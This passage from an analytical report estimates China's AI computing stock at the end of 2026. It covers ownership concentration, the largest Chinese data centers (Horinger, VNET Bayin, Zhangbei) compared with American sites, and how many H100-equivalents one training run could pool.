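| In-country stock, end of 2026 | about 2.8 million |

A range of about 2.2 to 4 million H100e seems fair. The central figure equals ChinaTalk's total for the end of 2025, but ChinaTalk's total includes a million H100e abroad, which the central figure excludes. If chips fail at 10% a year instead of 5%, the central figure drops to about 2.6 million.

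### China's share of the world total

China's share of world computing power has been falling even as its stock grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the 20 million H100e of leading chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Together with about a million from Chinese makers, that makes at least 44 million H100e. China's 3.1 million, before deducting failures, would be about 7% of that total, down from 9% or 10% a year earlier. The true share is lower, because the total leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD added in 2026.

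China's share again looks larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to have about 13% of the world market for cloud accelerators in 2026, by chip count. In computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

### How to measure concentration

Concentration matters because a government or company that wants to use many chips at once has to deal with their owners. A stock of 2 million H100e is much easier to organise if four companies own most of it than if a thousand do.

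The two standard measures of concentration are the top-four share and the Herfindahl index. The top-four share is the percentage of the total that the four largest owners hold together. The Herfindahl index, which also reflects how unequal the owners' shares are, is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. It is 10,000 if one owner has everything, 2,500 (4 × 25²) if four owners have 25% each, and 100 if a hundred owners have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same index.

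Epoch AI has left the breakdown by Chinese customer for future work, so any calculation has to start from rough estimates for each company. The four largest owners in China are probably ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Most estimates count Huawei as a seller, but it also runs a large cloud business on its own chips. If it kept between 10% and 25% of the Ascends it made by the end of 2025, it held 70,000 to 175,000 H100e. Baidu is less likely to be in the top four, since its upper estimate is 110,000 H100e.

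| Owner | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 105,000 | 235,000 |
| Alibaba | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Tencent | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Huawei | 70,000 | 175,000 |
| Smuggled chips held by these four | 0 | 180,000 |
| Total | 315,000 | 960,000 |
| Share of the 1.82 million in China | 17% | 53% |
| Herfindahl index | about 90 | about 750 |

The high case puts Alibaba and Tencent slightly below the upper estimates for each company, because the large internet companies cannot all have had the maximum share of Nvidia's legal sales. The index also includes Baidu and the three carriers, and treats all other holders as too small to affect it. Ownership is about as concentrated as in a market with 110 equal owners in the low case and 13 in the high case.

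The low-case index could be misleading, because most of the stock in that case has unidentified owners. If each of them had 60,000 H100e, as much as Tencent has in the low case, there would be about 25 of them and the index would be around 350, still well below the high case.

The ranges for legal Nvidia chips are the best-supported inputs, while the split of Chinese-made chips is mostly judgement and Huawei's own share is close to a guess. There is no good evidence on who holds the smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of the stock. In the high case, the top four hold 40% of them. If small cloud companies bought nearly all of them, the top four's high-case share of the whole stock would fall from 53% to 43%.

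A top-four share of about a third is a sensible central guess, but anything from a fifth to a half would fit the evidence.

The result also depends on who counts as one owner. The central government controls all three carriers, which together had 80,000 to 150,000 H100e. Counted as one owner, they could rank above Tencent or Huawei. Adding city computing centers and state laboratories would bring the state's holdings to 135,000 to 320,000 H100e, possibly more than ByteDance's. But a city government and China Mobile have different managers and budgets, so treating them as one owner assumes coordination that may not exist.

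### The American comparison

In the United States, ownership is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs, the accelerators Google designs.

These figures give a minimum for both measures. Without Google, the other four companies have about 46% of the world total. The largest three of them must have at least three-quarters of that, or 34.5%, so the top-four share is at least 59%. The Herfindahl index is lowest if the four are equal, with 11.5% each:

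25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150

Even this minimum is well above the high case for China. It also understates American concentration, because the shares are of all the world's chips, including China's. The five companies have about 75% of the computing power that isn't Chinese-owned.

The difference in scale is larger than the difference in concentration. Google has 20 to 50 times as much computing power as ByteDance owns in China, and more than twice as much as all owners in China combined. China would therefore have to pool the computing power of many owners to assemble an amount that one American company already controls.

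In both countries, the share of chips a company owns is not the same as the share it uses. Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI research, its products and its cloud customers.

Counting chips used abroad makes an especially large difference for ByteDance. It may have been using about 200,000 H100e in Johor at the end of 2025, roughly as much as it owned in China. That would give it 11% to 15% of all the computing power Chinese companies could use, compared with 6% to 13% of the stock inside the country. Once complete, the Johor cluster would have around 600,000 H100e, and ByteDance would depend more on chips it rents in Malaysia than on those it owns in China.

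## The largest clusters known to exist or to be planned

A national total counts every chip equally, whether it is in a cluster of 100,000 or a university server room. The largest site shows how many chips one operator has managed to house, power, cool and connect in one place, which is harder than buying them. China's largest site with a published estimate has about 123,000 H100e, roughly 4% of the country's likely stock at the end of 2026, compared with nearly 1.5 million at the largest site in the United States.

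The size of a site is an upper limit on what one training run could use there, because a site may not be a single training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, even if no network joins them, and an owner can divide a site among many customers.

### Measuring a data center from outside

Company announcements tend to give a data center's planned size. Tenders give more detail about chips but mostly cover state-controlled buyers. In the United States, permits for backup generators often show how much power a site can draw, but not every country publishes such documents.

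Satellite images are especially useful in China. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, work out how much power the computers can use, and divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The type of chip is harder to establish because buildings with different chips look much the same from above. Epoch AI usually infers it from the chips the owner was buying at the time.

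Epoch AI has two databases of AI clusters. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, describes the older one and estimates that its 500 or so clusters covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. To protect their sources, Pilz and colleagues remove the names of Chinese clusters and round the figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000. The newer database names its sites and covers about 46% of world capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Few of its sites are Chinese. *The Build-out*, a Globaia chart based on the same data, had three Chinese sites out of 86 in September 2026 and attributes the small number to the limits of what open sources can verify.

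### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. They excluded a group of nearly identical buildings to the north, which had far fewer cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that about 76% of the racks in the district are occupied, so its power figures are lower than the cooling alone would suggest.

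| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Power that the cooling in four buildings can support | 286 MW |
| Multiplied by 76% rack occupancy | about 217 MW |
| After removing the building that is not yet running | 170 MW |
| Chips that would use this power | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e |

There is good evidence that three of the buildings are running. Coloured streaks on the images show that cooling fans were turning. The images also show water vapour above one building's towers and cars parked outside another.

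The number of chips is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The occupancy rate is for the whole district, not for Huawei's buildings specifically. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye also infer the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold, so the site cannot be used to check those estimates independently.

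Horinger's size helps in estimating how many Ascends Huawei keeps for itself. By the counts Cottier and Bye use, Huawei had sold or deployed 910Bs and 910Cs totalling about 890,000 H100e by the end of March 2026. Horinger has 9% of that. Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, is probably at least as large, which would bring the share to about 18%, so the earlier guess of 10% to 25% looks reasonable.

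At the end of 2025, the date used for most national totals, Horinger had only one working building, with 19,000 H100e. Two more opened by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects a fourth to bring the site to 104,000 H100e in December. A fifth, with Ascend 950s, would bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

### The other large sites in operation

| Site | Owner of the chips | Estimated chips | H100e | Power for computers | Date |
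|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | 160,000 Ascend 910Cs | 123,000 | 221 MW | October 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger, Hohhot | Huawei | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, 8,000 910Bs | 81,000 | 170 MW | August 2026 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Huawei | no figure | similar to Horinger or slightly more | no figure | November 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 213,000 H20s | 32,000 | 169 MW | January 2026 |

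All of these are outside estimates, not figures confirmed by the owners.

VNET is a Chinese company that builds data centers for others. It has said the VNET Bayin campus is meant for large language models, including training, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The estimate of 123,000 H100e may be a little high, because Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at both VNET Bayin and Horinger but calculates about 15% more computing power per megawatt at VNET Bayin. At Horinger's ratio, VNET Bayin would have about 107,000 H100e.

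Epoch AI projects that VNET Bayin will grow to 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. The projected power is more plausible than the projected number of chips. Satellite images show steady construction, and Epoch AI expects another building to be running by the end of 2026. But the extra 265,000 H100e would require about 350,000 more 910Cs, which is most of the 430,000 that Huawei could make in 2026 before running out of foreign memory. The same increase would require about 530,000 Ascend 950DTs.

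The ranking of Alibaba's Zhangbei site depends on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives it almost the same electrical power as Horinger but less than half the computing power, because it assumes that the chips are H20s. The 213,000 H20s in Epoch AI's data, as reproduced by Globaia (2026), would be about a seventh of all the H20s Nvidia sold. Their total memory bandwidth would equal that of 254,000 H100s, compared with about 155,000 for VNET Bayin's 910Cs. Zhangbei may therefore be the best of the four sites for generating answers and the worst for training.

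TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes a 760-acre island of former rice fields at Wuhu, where Huawei and all three carriers are building data centers. Their combined capacity would be large, but the four owners would have to agree before anyone could use it as one cluster.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were Ascends, the cluster would amount to between 17,000 H100e (all 910Bs) and 38,000 H100e (all 910Cs). Baidu's 30,000 Kunlun chips come to about 4,000 H100e. Alibaba and China Telecom's joint site, described in Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*, would add only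 about 1,500 H100e if its chips matched the average speed of T-Head's earlier ones, though the Zhenwu may be faster.

More data centers are under construction. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists a ByteDance project in Datong and Ulanqab and a China Telecom project at Lin-gang. The ByteDance project may overlap with VNET Bayin, so adding the two together could count the same chips twice.

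### DeepSeek's order for Ulanqab

DeepSeek plans to build its own data center in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing. It wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Each chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the order converts to

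160,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 81,000 H100e.

That is the same as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models, so memory bandwidth is the better measure, and by that measure they equal about 190,000 H100s.

凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that delivery of DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips could take more than a year because Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand in 2026. Epoch AI's production estimate allows for 320,000, so DeepSeek's order would take half of them if Huawei filled it at once. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cannot serve its V4-Pro model to as many customers as it would like, and expects to cut the model's price sharply once the new Huawei systems are available.

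ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) says DeepSeek hopes to open part of its planned 1-gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, and will also rent capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's figures for the next building at Horinger imply about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT, so 160,000 would need about 280 megawatts. Filling the campus with 950DTs would give between 200,000 and 280,000 H100e, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

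Money may also be a problem. At about $20,000 a chip, the order would cost $3.2 billion, nearly half of the $7 billion DeepSeek raised in its latest funding round. The full campus would cost far more than that under Epoch AI's standard assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is based on American costs. Chinese data centers are usually cheaper, but DeepSeek would still need much more capital, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

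DeepSeek has no current plan to train on the 950DTs and has so far relied on Nvidia chips for training. According to ServerNews, the US government believes that DeepSeek has used restricted Nvidia Blackwells at a data center in Inner Mongolia. A Bloomberg source cited by Tom's Hardware says that Z.AI has finished a 1-gigawatt data center for training its GLM models entirely on Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power about 665,000 chips. Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs to all customers by March 2026, so most of Z.AI's data center is probably still empty.

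### Envision's million GPUs

Envision, a Chinese green-energy company, opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. The company says the site has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and can support a million GPUs working in parallel (Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). With a million GPUs running, it would be by far the largest AI site in China and perhaps in the world.

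The numbers are plausible for the finished power supply, since they allow 2 kilowatts per chip and a 910C at Horinger needs about 1.5 kilowatts for computing, or 2.1 with a typical allowance for cooling. But a million chips is more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. HostZealot's *China Launches World's Largest AI Super Data Center for 1 Million Accelerators* (2026) says Envision has opened only the first phase. Envision has not named the chips or a customer.

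Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions three months after the opening and named only VNET Bayin and Wuhu as likely to match Horinger. This makes a large number of chips at Envision's campus less likely but does not rule it out, because they examined only some of the candidates closely. In a list of working clusters, the safest chip count to enter for the campus is "unknown", and a million would be a mistake.

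### Huawei's SuperCluster

Huawei sells its chips in groups called SuperPoDs, its name for the supernodes described earlier. An Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, or about 4,100 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) reports that Huawei plans to join 64 of these SuperPoDs into a SuperCluster. It would have 524,288 chips and 524 EFLOPS of 8-bit computing, or 265,000 H100e.

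When Huawei announced the SuperCluster design in September 2025, it compared the system with Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investors' newsletter, repeats the claim that the SuperCluster would be 2.5 times as large and 1.3 times as powerful. The second figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 200,000 H100e for the first Colossus in February 2025, since dividing the SuperCluster's 265,000 H100e by 1.3 gives 204,000. But Colossus was already running when Huawei made the comparison, while the SuperCluster was only planned, and the newer Colossus 2 is now more than five times as powerful as the SuperCluster would be.

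Huawei cannot have built a full SuperCluster in 2026, because one would need more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The first 950DT cluster, which opened in southern China in November, cost too little to contain even one full SuperPoD at the expected price. Supply is so tight that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell the chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei has also announced a later SuperCluster with more than a million chips (TechRadar, *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD*). The SuperClusters are designs that a customer could order, so they should be listed as products rather than sites.

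| Project | Stated size | Running so far | H100e if completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin expansion | 700 MW in 2027 | 221 MW | 388,000 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 1 GW, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | nothing reported | 81,000 for the order |
| Z.AI | 1 GW of Chinese chips | an unknown part | 200,000 to 500,000 with Huawei chips |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 2 GW, a million GPUs | first phase, contents unknown | 500,000 to 770,000 with Huawei chips |
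| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 Ascend 950DTs | no complete system reported | 265,000 |

### The American sites

The American figures come from Epoch AI's database in late November 2026, and the Chinese ones from the same database.

| Site | Power for computers | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
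| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Together the five American sites have about 4.9 million H100e, well above the 2.8 million estimated for all of China at the end of 2026. Colossus 2 alone has more than half as many as China.

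These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, behind New Carlisle. That month, Cottier and Bye calculated that Colossus 2 had 14 times the computing power of Horinger. The latest figure raises that to 18 times.

Colossus 2 has 12 times the computing power of VNET Bayin but less than six times the electrical power, because its chips do about twice as much computing per megawatt. China can narrow the gap by building larger sites, which it seems able to do. But with its current chips, China would need about twice as much power to match an American site, and far more chips than Huawei can supply.

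China's largest sites are about two years behind the largest American ones. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size in August 2026. If VNET Bayin grows as projected, it will pass 300,000 H100e in 2027, about two years after the first American site did. By 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have more than 2,200 megawatts, three times what VNET Bayin is expected to have.

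The largest cluster that a Chinese company uses may be outside China. ByteDance may have had 200,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, Malaysia, at the end of 2025, more than VNET Bayin had ten months later.

### Could a larger Chinese site have escaped notice?

The four Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data have a little over 300,000 H100e in total, assuming that Wuhu matches Horinger. Nearly nine-tenths of China's stock is therefore at other sites, and much of it could be in clusters that nobody has described publicly.

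A much larger site full of Ascends would be hard to miss. At VNET Bayin's ratio of power to computing capacity, 300,000 H100e would need about 540 megawatts, with rows of cooling equipment to match. A site using Nvidia's newest chips would be easier to overlook, because some 40,000 smuggled Blackwells would equal about 100,000 H100e but need only around 85 megawatts, half as much as Horinger. Even if Epoch AI found such a site, it might assume the chips were Ascends and estimate the site's computing capacity at less than half the true figure.

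A large site of older Nvidia chips is also possible. Bloomberg reported plans for 115,000 restricted chips in western China, with about 80,500 at one site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. If its owners obtained the chips, that site would equal Horinger in H100e and be considerably better for training.

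## From the national stock to one training run

China has roughly 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, but a single training run could use only a small part of that. In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform about 10^28 operations a year, twenty times what training Grok 4 took. Epoch AI still thought the chips were probably not enough to train a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, many were being used to serve users, and large clusters of them ran inefficiently.

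A chain of factors turns these objections into a number:

in-country stock × share suited to training × share in working order × share that owners can release from present services × share that they can connect = chips for one run

Dividing the result by the stock gives the poolable share. Reasonable evidence supports the first three terms, but the last two are based partly on guesses.

### Chips suited to training

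The table divides the stock by type, using the midpoint of each range estimated earlier. It does not deduct failures or retirements, so it adds up to a little over 3.1 million H100e.

| Chips | H100e | Share | Use in a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800s, H200s and smuggled chips | 990,000 | 31% | Good |
| Ascend 910C | 780,000 | 25% | Possible, at low efficiency |
| Ascend 910B and 950DT | 340,000 | 11% | Possible, but the 910B is old and the 950DT scarce |
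| H20, A100, A800 and AMD chips | 345,000 | 11% | Poor |
| Ascend 950PR | 330,000 | 10% | Poor, because its memory is slow |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 390,000 | 12% | Poor, because the designs are incompatible |

The low value for this factor, 30%, counts only the good Nvidia chips. In support of this value, Tech Buzz China reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

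That is too strict as a central value, because Meituan has shown that Chinese chips can train a large model. Its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses about 48 billion for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 10^25 operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or something similar. If 50,000 of those can train a large model, 910Cs should be able to as well. Adding the 910Cs gives a central value of 55%, and also adding the 910Bs and 950DTs gives a high value of about 65%.

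### Chips in working order

The figure of 2.8 million already excludes chips that have failed for good, so this factor covers only chips that owners have bought but not yet put into service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips go into service between one and a half and six months after Nvidia records their sale. China added about 1.2 million H100e in 2026. If they arrived evenly over the year, between 150,000 and 600,000 were not yet in service at the end of it, or 5% to 21% of the stock.

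That gives a range of 80% to 95%, with a central value of 90%. The delay estimates are based on American data centers. Chinese data centers could take longer if they have to wait for Huawei's networking equipment, or less time if their buildings are already finished.

### Chips that owners can release

No large Chinese company publishes how it divides its chips between training and inference (serving users), so the best evidence comes from American laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training.

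The final training run is a much smaller part. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. OpenAI's whole bill for rented computing that year was about $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its spending therefore divided roughly like this:

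| Use of OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | 7% |
| Experiments, generated training data and other R&D | 66% |
| Serving users and everything else | 26% |

The 7% is an average over the year. If the final runs happened one at a time and took 100 days in total, they would have used about a quarter of OpenAI's computing power on those days.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent resemble Google and Meta more than OpenAI, because they also run cloud businesses or recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's capacity evenly between recommendation and frontier AI. If a Chinese company devotes half its chips to frontier AI and half of those to R&D, it can free a quarter of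 its chips for a training run without switching off any product. Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk gives nearly the same share, about 23%, with 128,000 of 558,000 installed H100e for training.

Training uses a quarter of all chips but a larger share of the suitable ones, because companies already reserve their best hardware for it. If Corvino's 128,000 H100e all came from the 55% of chips that suit large runs, 42% of those chips would already be doing training. The central value for the share one run could use is lower, at 35%, because the chips already doing training belong to about twenty developers, some of whom would refuse to stop their own projects. The low value, 15%, is the share of capacity that would be left for training in 2030 if inference took the 85% that Liu Wenqiang predicted. The high value, 70%, is a guess at what a government could obtain if it were willing to disrupt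 services.

### Chips that owners can connect

The central values so far give about 485,000 H100e that are suitable, running and available. The chips are in many places and belong to at least two incompatible families.

The known sites indicate roughly how many of the available chips could work together. The central value is 25%, which matches the estimated 123,000 H100e at VNET Bayin in Ulanqab. The low value of 10% is about 49,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's Horinger campus had in May 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The high value of 60% is about 290,000 H100e, roughly the combined total of VNET Bayin, Horinger and Huawei's Wuhu campus. These values assume that owners would clear a whole site for the run and move its other work elsewhere.

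Mixing chips from different makers would add little. According to Tech Buzz China, their software, communication systems and number formats differ too much for owners to simply combine them in one tightly linked cluster, and there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips. The chain therefore excludes all chips outside the main family. Excluding the small makers barely changes the estimate, since even Cambricon's 2025 shipments come to only about 30,000 H100e. Excluding either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips lowers it much more, because each has a large share of the suitable chips.

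It is less clear whether distance would prevent two sites from sharing a training run. VNET Bayin and Horinger are a little over 100 kilometres apart and probably both use 910Cs. A signal's round trip between them could take only one or two milliseconds, so the amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. A full set of updates for a model the size of LongCat is about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take 26 seconds to send over a 1-terabit-a-second link. A cluster of 120,000 H100e might process each batch of text in only about a second. The two sites would therefore need either far more capacity between them or much less frequent updates, which can make the training less effective.

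*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-center contractor Introl, is much more optimistic. It describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that held for a very large training run, distance would hardly reduce the poolable share. But the efficiency loss depends on the model's size and how often the sites exchange updates, so no single percentage applies to every run. The high value of 60% already assumes that training across a few sites works well.

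### The poolable share

| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-country stock, end of 2026 (H100e) | 2.2 million | 2.8 million | 4.0 million | 1.8 |
| Suited to training | 30% | 55% | 65% | 2.2 |
| In working order | 80% | 90% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Released from present services | 15% | 35% | 70% | 4.7 |
| Connected | 10% | 25% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Chips for one run (H100e) | 8,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 million | 130 |

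The central estimate is that one training run could use about 120,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or 4% of China's stock. The largest source of uncertainty is how many chips are connected to each other, followed by how many their holders would release for a single run. Better evidence on smuggling or Huawei's output would narrow the estimate of the total stock, but knowing how many chips are at China's ten largest sites would improve the final estimate much more.

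The five factors are very unlikely to be all low or all high. If their errors are unrelated, applying the earlier approximation for the national total to ratios instead of differences gives a range of about 30,000 to 400,000 H100e, or 1% to 14% of the central stock. The 8,000 in the low column is too low because Meituan's 50,000 chips would amount to about 17,000 H100e even if they were all 910Bs.

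The factors depend on each other, though, because an owner chooses which chips to release. It can move its chatbot to H20s and 950PRs, which are good at inference, to free a large cluster of 910Cs. The released chips are then also the suitable and connected ones, so multiplying average shares gives too low a result. A shortage of HBM would have the opposite effect, because Huawei would make more 950PRs and fewer chips for training, and the existing 910Cs would be harder to replace and so harder to release.

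The result could also be too low because later stages of training need less connection between chips. After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Most of that work is generating the answers, which separate copies of the model can do at different sites. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) guesses that this and other post-training would take 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026. If so, China could use scattered H20s for much of that 60% and keep its tightly connected clusters for the other 40%.

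### From chips to training compute

The size of a training run in operations is

H100e × peak speed × efficiency × time

An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. With 100,000 H100e and an efficiency of 35%, the result is

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. For the Nvidia chips in China, 35% is good, since it is the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for the first stage of training on H800s. If the developer uses 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, the same chips could do up to twice as many calculations in the same time.

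For Huawei's chips, Tech Buzz China uses an efficiency of 30%, which Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. It also assumes that failures, restarts and communication delays limit a large cluster to making progress 40% to 75% of the time. Its central estimate for LongCat implies about 60%, so the overall efficiency is about 18% (0.30 × 0.60).

| Chips in the run (H100e) | Huawei chips at 18%, 100 days | Nvidia chips at 35%, 100 days |
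|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| 120,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 400,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 12 × 10^26 |

The true gap between the two columns may be larger. In Tech Buzz China's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight to ten times the training output of a 910C, but its H100e rating is only about three times as high. By that measure, 100,000 H100e of 910Cs would do as much training work as 32,000 to 41,000 H100e of GB300s.

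Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. With the central estimate of 120,000 H100e, China could match it in about 140 days on Nvidia chips or 270 days on Huawei's. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and companies rarely publish their training compute, so there have probably been larger runs since. One unofficial estimate puts the largest American models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27. If the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute had continued from Grok 4, a leading run in December 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27. That is probably too high, since Epoch AI notes that the growth of training runs has slowed while companies have kept building data centers.

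A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer unusual. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data, and the trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The pool looks larger when compared with known Chinese runs. Tech Buzz China estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming it was trained on as much text as LongCat. The central pool could do between 8 and 15 times as much in 100 days. Tech Buzz China also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run of K3's size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. China could therefore train models much larger than its known ones if companies gave up some of their separate projects, though a larger run does not guarantee a proportionally better model.

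### One company, several companies or the state

The central estimate does not specify who organises the run. The table applies the chain to three possible organisers, keeping the suitable share at 55% and the share in working order at 90%. The shares for release and connection are judgements.

| | ByteDance alone | Four largest owners by agreement | State requisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock in China (H100e) | 250,000 | 930,000 | 2.8 million |
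| Suited and in working order (H100e) | 124,000 | 460,000 | 1.39 million |
| Released | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Connected | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Chips for one run (H100e) | 43,000 | 92,000 | 290,000 |
| Operations in 100 days, Huawei chips | 0.7 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Operations in 100 days, Nvidia chips | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 8.7 × 10^26 |

ByteDance's starting figure is the midpoint of its estimated range for the end of 2025, increased in line with the national stock. A single company can set its own priorities and has a reason to keep its training chips together, so the shares of its chips that could be released and connected are high. If ByteDance is the user of VNET Bayin, it might gather up to 123,000 H100e at that site alone. It could also train abroad, at least until the US limits on remote access take full effect in February 2027.

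Smaller developers have far fewer chips. Tech Buzz China reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. These amount to between 8,000 and 12,000 H100e, depending on the chip model.

Agreements between rivals are plausible. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Chinese start-ups are also used to working on other companies' machines. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its R&D computing and that Z.ai seems to rely mainly on outside suppliers. Renting one large cluster is much simpler than dividing a run among four owners, so an agreement would probably add the most if it let one developer use another company's best site. However, the owner would have to delay its own next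 model and may not consider any rent worth the delay.

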